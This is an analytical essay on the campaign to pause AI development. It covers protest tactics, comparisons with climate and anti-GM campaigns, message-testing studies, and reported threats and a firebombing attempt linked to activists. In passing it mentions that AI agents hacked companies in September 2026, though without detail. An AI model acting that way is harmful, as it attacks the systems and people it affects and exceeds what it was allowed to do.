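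Clare (2023), in *Pausing AI might be good policy, but it's bad politics*, criticised the demand for a pause on different grounds. He compared AI campaigners with people who oppose new housing near their homes. Those people usually ask for homes that are affordable, attractive and kind to local wildlife, which is hard to argue with, rather than say they are against building. Clare wanted AI campaigners to do the same by demanding that companies prove a powerful new model safe before releasing it. One reader replied that this proposal amounts to a pause if nobody can yet prove a model safe.

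Charlie Harrison, who wrote *Go Mobilize*, doubted the comparison. Housing involves no geopolitical rivalry, and builders are much weaker than AI companies, so he thought the harder problem of pausing AI might need a more radical message. His example was Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 and, he argued, brought the more moderate target of 2050 into the mainstream. Parliament did adopt the 2050 target in June 2019, two months after the group's largest protests. The protests may have made the law easier to pass, but the idea did not come from them, since the government had already asked its climate advisers about a net-zero date in October 2018, the month Extinction Rebellion launched.

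### Threats and violence

The evidence so far concerns nonviolent protest. Wasow's work on the 1960s linked violent protests to lost votes, which gives AI campaigners reason to fear violence in particular. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote the Lab's 2025 report on the AI safety movement, said that a radical flank can raise the salience of an issue to everyone's benefit, but that violence can leave the whole movement "tarnished".

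She was speaking shortly after a lockdown at OpenAI's San Francisco offices in November 2025. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that callers told police Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had threatened to go to the offices and "murder people". Kirchner had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026. He and his co-founder had both been involved in PauseAI, but Elmore says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law. Stop AI says it removed both men in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

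On 10 April 2026 someone tried to firebomb Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. The 20-year-old suspect also went to OpenAI's headquarters, where he tried to break the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. His known links to the campaign groups are slight. PauseAI said he had joined its public chat server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. One, from December 2025, said it was "time to actually act". Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

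Researchers and activists disagree about how much responsibility these groups bear for violence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longstanding critic of the groups, told Goldman that constant talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of campaign groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can feed extremism too. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said that nonviolent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Two incidents cannot settle the question, but they do show how easily people confuse the groups. After the attack, PauseAI, which bans all lawbreaking, appeared in the same headline as a group that split from it over that rule.

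### Who made AI a political issue?

AI became much more prominent in politics in 2026, and protesters can claim some credit. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht opposes a pause but describes growing demonstrations and growing interest among lawmakers as successes for its supporters. He says these culminated in a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres, which would deprive new models of the computing power they need.

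The bill is an ambiguous success, however, because data centres also have opponents who are not motivated by extinction risk. Residents object to their demands on water and electricity, and would do so if PauseAI did not exist. The same ambiguity applies to the midterm elections in November. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. AI incidents were also making news without campaigners' help. September's rush of sign-ups to PauseAI UK followed such news, so in this case greater salience seems to have brought in campaigners, rather than campaigners increasing salience.

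The marches may have had an effect, but a general rise in attention to AI is poor evidence for one. The evidence is stronger for Insulate Britain because hardly anyone was talking about insulation before its roadblocks, which began on a known date. A comparable test for PauseAI would count mentions of a pause or a treaty in the weeks before and after a march, rather than mentions of AI, which are everywhere. It would also need to avoid weeks with a major AI incident, and few weeks in the autumn of 2026 were free of one.

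If protest did help to put AI on the agenda, more protest may now add little to public awareness. The Lab suspected that Just Stop Oil achieved less in 2022 than Extinction Rebellion had in 2019 partly because most British people were already worried about the climate. It suggested that campaigners might do better to publicise neglected parts of an issue. By that reasoning, PauseAI might do better to publicise the treaty, which is the neglected part of its issue.

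## Whether lessons from climate protest carry over to AI

Most of Social Change Lab's evidence about protest comes from climate campaigns, so its value to AI campaigners depends partly on how alike the two causes are. The Lab's staff think they are alike enough for AI campaigners to learn from climate protest. In *AI is on the march. Is the AI safety movement ready?*, Rogers, Ostarek and Nadel (2025) described an AI safety movement that was small, concentrated in the Global North, and split between people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction. They wanted better coordination and more money for decentralised public campaigns. Transformer quotes their view that movements may suit AI particularly well because the technology is fast-moving and unpredictable.

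They also reported that civic safety initiatives receive less than 0.1 per cent of global AI funding. This is a poor benchmark, because most AI funding is commercial investment, and no protest movement has a budget close to that of the industry it opposes.

### Five conditions for a movement

In *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a June 2025 essay for Waging Nonviolence, the Lab argued that a mass movement needs grievances, trigger events, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunities. It found AI short of all five. The Lab says these conditions consistently decide whether a movement catches on, but nearly all its examples are movements that did, so they can't show how often a cause meets all five and still fails. The essay also wrongly credits the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams, a Detroit man whom a facial recognition system misidentified, with pushing San Francisco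 to ban the technology. San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, and police arrested Williams in January 2020.

The list still helps show what has changed since, and grievances have grown the most. In 2025 the Lab thought people were more infatuated with AI than afraid of it. King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* reported that 41 per cent of the public said they were afraid of AI, and only 24 per cent thought it was positive for humanity. A second King's survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, found that 42 per cent deliberately limited their use of it, mostly over privacy and security.

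More than 800 community groups in 49 US states were organising against data centres by mid-2026, according to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a tech founder who is new to AI safety. Climate Advocacy Lab's *AI Usage and Attitudes in the Climate Movement* (2026) describes data centres as the main focus of advocacy on climate and AI. Very little of this opposition is about extinction. The founder's essay cites Seismic Foundation surveys in which concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, though the surveys predate the incidents of September 2026.

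Those incidents, in which AI agents hacked companies, are the closest thing AI has had to a trigger event. The Lab wrote that such events mostly amplify existing movements, and consistent with this, PauseAI UK's sign-ups jumped when the news broke. But the Lab's examples of triggers were Chernobyl and the murder of George Floyd. The hacks had no victim most people could name, which may be one reason so few of those who signed up went on to march.

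The AI campaign still has no equivalent of Greta Thunberg, and some campaigners have started paying well-known people to publicize their message instead. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that all the videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, while one paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million. This solves the problem of reach, but the viewers are the creator's followers and have not joined a campaign.

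According to the same article, wealthy tech donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on AI safety nonprofits over the past decade. Little of that money seems to have gone into organising the public. The Lab raised only about $240,000 in a year for all its work on AI, climate and animals, according to Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. On the other side, a super PAC (an American campaign fund with no limit on donations) aligned with OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has $125 million.

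Political opportunities vary by country. Labour came to power in Britain promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models, but according to *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025), the government has since chosen a lighter approach. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, and the Illinois law requires annual independent audits. However, the US federal government has set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. These are all openings for regulation, but not yet for a pause.

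### Where the comparison with climate is weakest

Climate campaigners can point to measured warming and to near-unanimous agreement among scientists about its cause. Nobody can measure the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and some people who work on AI's harms think that risk is a distraction. The Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, has called the idea "corporate-funded junk science".

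Without a measurement, it is also hard for campaigners to know whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners could move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying, but a fall in extinction risk would have no visible effect.

The climate movement also had decades of grassroots organising behind it when Thunberg began her school strike in 2018. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of British abolitionism, which he says changed the public's mind very quickly. But Transformer points out that 20 years passed between the founding of the abolitionists' committee in 1787 and the ban on the slave trade, and slavery itself lasted three more decades. Most people who want a pause don't think they have that long. In *The current AI strategic landscape*, a veteran campaigner sees the same contest as in climate, with the public and experts against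 companies and governments, but doubts there is time for slow progress.

The most important difference may be whose agreement campaigners need. Every ton of carbon dioxide kept out of the atmosphere helps a little, so a town, a company or a single country can each grant part of what climate campaigners want. A pause on AI in one country could leave developers elsewhere to carry on, and might even help them catch up. PauseAI therefore asks for a treaty, which protesters can't secure by persuading only their own government. For the same reason, the San Francisco marchers asked each company to stop only if the others did.

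AI is a less polarised issue than climate. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become strongly polarising in advanced democracies. Felix de Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US who used to work on environmental policy, told Transformer that his movement must avoid what happened to climate in America "at all costs".

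### The campaign against GM crops

Charlie Harrison chose a different precedent in 2023, the European campaign against genetically modified crops. He was only 50 to 60 per cent confident that the comparison was useful, but it has some clear advantages. The campaigners wanted to stop a new and profitable technology and faced rich companies. They won without a disaster to point to, and with what Harrison considered a weaker scientific case than AI campaigners have.

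Opponents of GM crops also won quickly. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 33 to 51 per cent in Britain and from 46 to 65 per cent in France. Events that helped to trigger this included an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, neither of which involved GM food. National governments began banning crops that the European Union had approved, supermarkets removed GM products from their shelves, and by 1999 the EU had in effect stopped approving new crops. Harrison found no marches of tens of thousands, but small stunts got plenty of coverage, such as when activists dressed as superheroes took over the offices of the seed company Monsanto.

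His main doubt was the lack of political allies, but he was also unsure how much leverage AI campaigners would have over companies and regulators. Shoppers could refuse to buy GM food, which gave supermarkets a strong reason to listen to them. AI companies were losing money on free products in the hope of much larger profits later, so a boycott would do them little harm. European countries could also act alone on GM crops, whereas the EU's AI Act sets one standard for all member states. Harrison thought the United States might be able to impose a temporary pause alone, because it controls the supply of advanced chips.

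Two parts of the comparison have become dated since 2023. Harrison was optimistic partly because AI companies lobbied no harder than the biotech industry had, though he warned that this could change. American biotech companies spent about $140 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and the super PAC aligned with OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz now has nearly that much on its own. Harrison also thought GM crops were a better precedent than nuclear power because there had been no warning of large-scale harm from AI. He gave an AI trying to hack a data centre as one example of a possible warning, and after September, nuclear power may be the closer match.

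The GM campaigners also won less than a pause. By 2018 farmers were growing less than 100,000 hectares of GM crops a year in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. That was a victory for people who didn't want GM food in European shops, but the same result with AI would be a failure for anyone who believes that a dangerous system built anywhere threatens everyone.

### Whether one movement can hold together

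Anton Leicht, the policy writer who opposes a pause, thinks that even a successful AI safety movement would be bad for AI safety. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), he argues that few people will protest over technical arguments about losing control of AI, so organisers will recruit people who are angry about jobs, the environment or big technology companies. He thinks those causes will eventually take over the movement because they are easier to explain and campaign on.

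Leicht also thinks movements are bad at changing their demands. Useful AI policy changes with the technology, but supporters rally around a simple demand and treat any change to it as betrayal. A movement built in 2023 around stopping at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would now be asking for something unworkable. His example of a successful single demand is the campaign for Britain to leave the EU, which united people with very different motives but could not rally them around another issue afterwards.

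The marches of 2026 give his first prediction some support. Placards at Pull the Plug's December march mentioned extinction, but the listed reasons for marching did not. PauseAI's history counts against his second prediction. In 2023 it wanted a halt to models more powerful than GPT-4. It now asks for a pause on frontier AI, wherever the frontier is at the time, and it has grown a great deal since 2023.

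Leicht also worries that protests will hurt the reputation of AI safety experts. Most people know little about the field, so they will judge all of it by its most visible protesters, just as it suffered for its links with Sam Bankman-Fried, the disgraced cryptocurrency billionaire. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike down a proposed ban on state AI laws, and Leicht thinks they did so because the public opposition looked spontaneous. If politicians come to believe that donors manufactured such opposition, they will discount it. He accepts that radicals can help moderates, but only when people can tell the two apart, as the Austrian climate experiment also suggested.

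This part of the argument is plausible but has little evidence to support it. Leicht says that senior officials in the Trump administration already dismiss advice they can trace to AI safety funders, but he gives no example of an official turning an expert away because of a protest.

Cathy Rogers was more hopeful when Transformer interviewed her two months later, though she was not answering Leicht directly. The climate movement includes local campaigners, activist shareholders and people who block roads, and they disagree about a lot. She thinks it holds together because they all want to slow and reverse global warming. She was much less sure that AI groups could find a shared goal like that, and suggested they start by meeting regularly to look for one.

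The campaign to pause AI has not yet settled on a single clear demand. The coalition behind the February march in London asked the government for both binding citizens' assemblies on AI and a global pause on frontier research, according to MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026). An assembly might well decide against a pause. In August a petition, *Sign if you agree* (2026), asked people to support a declaration with principles such as "Keep Humans in Charge" and "No Concentration of Power". A wide range of people could sign that, but their signatures would not show a politician whether any of them wanted AI development to stop.

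De Simone has a better answer to Leicht. He says PauseAI US welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. The Leave campaign worked the same way, with one demand that people supported for many reasons. Requiring agreement on solutions does shrink the pool of supporters, because someone fighting a data centre over its water use has no particular reason to want a treaty on training runs.

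Leicht would prefer separate, narrow groups, each speaking for people with an obvious stake in one issue. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that worked on legislation against sexual abuse imagery of children. The fight over data centres suggests that narrow groups can be powerful. By the founder's figures, local opposition stalled $156 billion of construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. It is unclear whether this opposition makes anyone safer from advanced AI.

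### Which messages move people to act

The direct evidence about AI comes from tests of messages, not protests. In the Lab's preregistered experiment of March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI, and then the Lab measured how willing they were to act. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results as scores on an index. Environmental harms scored highest, at 100, job loss scored 58, damage to relationships scored 38, and human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

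The essay does not explain the scale for these scores. The top harm scores exactly 100, so the Lab probably set the others relative to it. If so, a score of 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of readers were willing to act. The order of the harms is safer to rely on than the gaps between their scores.

More than a quarter of the participants also signed a real petition for AI regulation. That is encouraging for campaigners in general, but the figure covers the whole sample, so it can't show which harm persuaded people to sign, and the petition didn't call for a pause. The Lab originally planned to compare eight groups. If it kept to that number, each had about 430 people, and a gap of less than about six percentage points in signing between any two groups could easily be chance.

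Transformer reported in the same month that new Lab research had found autonomous weapons to be the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat. This may or may not be the same study, but it need not conflict with the index, because people can see a threat without acting on it. Armed drones are frightening, but an ordinary person can do little about them, and in the Lab's experiment anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Similarly, job loss is often the first harm people mention in surveys, but it came well behind the environment on the index.

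An earlier study, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach and colleagues, 2025), also found that existential risk was the weakest theme. It tested messages on 1,063 people, and those about jobs and children did best. The two studies differ on which theme works best, partly because the Lab did not test harm to children separately. Their shared finding about the weakest theme is the most useful result in either study.

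Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result by saying that people avoid thinking about death, struggle to imagine exponential change, and need a story with someone to rescue. The first and third reasons can't be the whole explanation. In June 1982 about a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, which also threatened to kill nearly everyone. Many of the marchers wanted a freeze on building more. But they had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and AI campaigners have nothing comparable to show.

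The founder thinks real behaviour confirms the Lab's ranking. PauseAI's London march in February drew about 300 people, while a petition in one small Pennsylvania town gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But these numbers are not comparable, because marching takes far more time than signing a petition. The townspeople were also asking for something their local officials could grant. PauseAI UK has grown rapidly since February, with extinction still at the centre of its case.

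PauseAI's growth is compatible with the experiments, which measure how the average adult reacts to a short text. A protest group can grow without persuading the average adult. A message that moves only one person in a hundred, but brings that person to every march, could score badly in a survey and still build an organisation. It would do less for PauseAI's plan to give politicians a constituency, which needs many ordinary voters who care about the issue.

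Many people now advise starting with harms closer to people's daily lives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a broader base to achieve its goals, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* calls for campaigners to go to unions, churches and town halls. The founder hopes that campaigns over children or data centres will win laws that create inspectors and reporting rules, which can later cover extreme risks, but admits that this is the least proven part of the argument. People recruited through these campaigns may also never take up extreme risks. One reader replied that he would join a movement against the harms AI is already doing, but not one focused on extinction risk, because he thinks the arguments for that risk are wrong.

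Extinction messages have also done better on other measures. Harrison cites experiments by the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, in which reading media coverage of the risk increased support for a pause. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with 10,800 people in the US and UK found that such coverage raised concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about more immediate harms. So PauseAI probably doesn't hurt other AI campaigns by talking about extinction. It may also need to talk about it, because worries about water or copyright don't naturally lead to calls for a worldwide halt in training.

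Harrison advised AI campaigners to keep warning about extinction but appeal to a different emotion. He thought slogans such as "10% chance of extinction is too high" invited people to weigh a risk, whereas successful movements accuse somebody of an injustice. Campaigners against GM crops, for example, called Monsanto "Monsatan". AI campaigners could attack company heads who say their product might kill everyone but keep building it. The Lab's finding about anger, three years later, gives this idea some support, but its index only compares harms with each other, so it doesn't show how well an angrier message about extinction would work.
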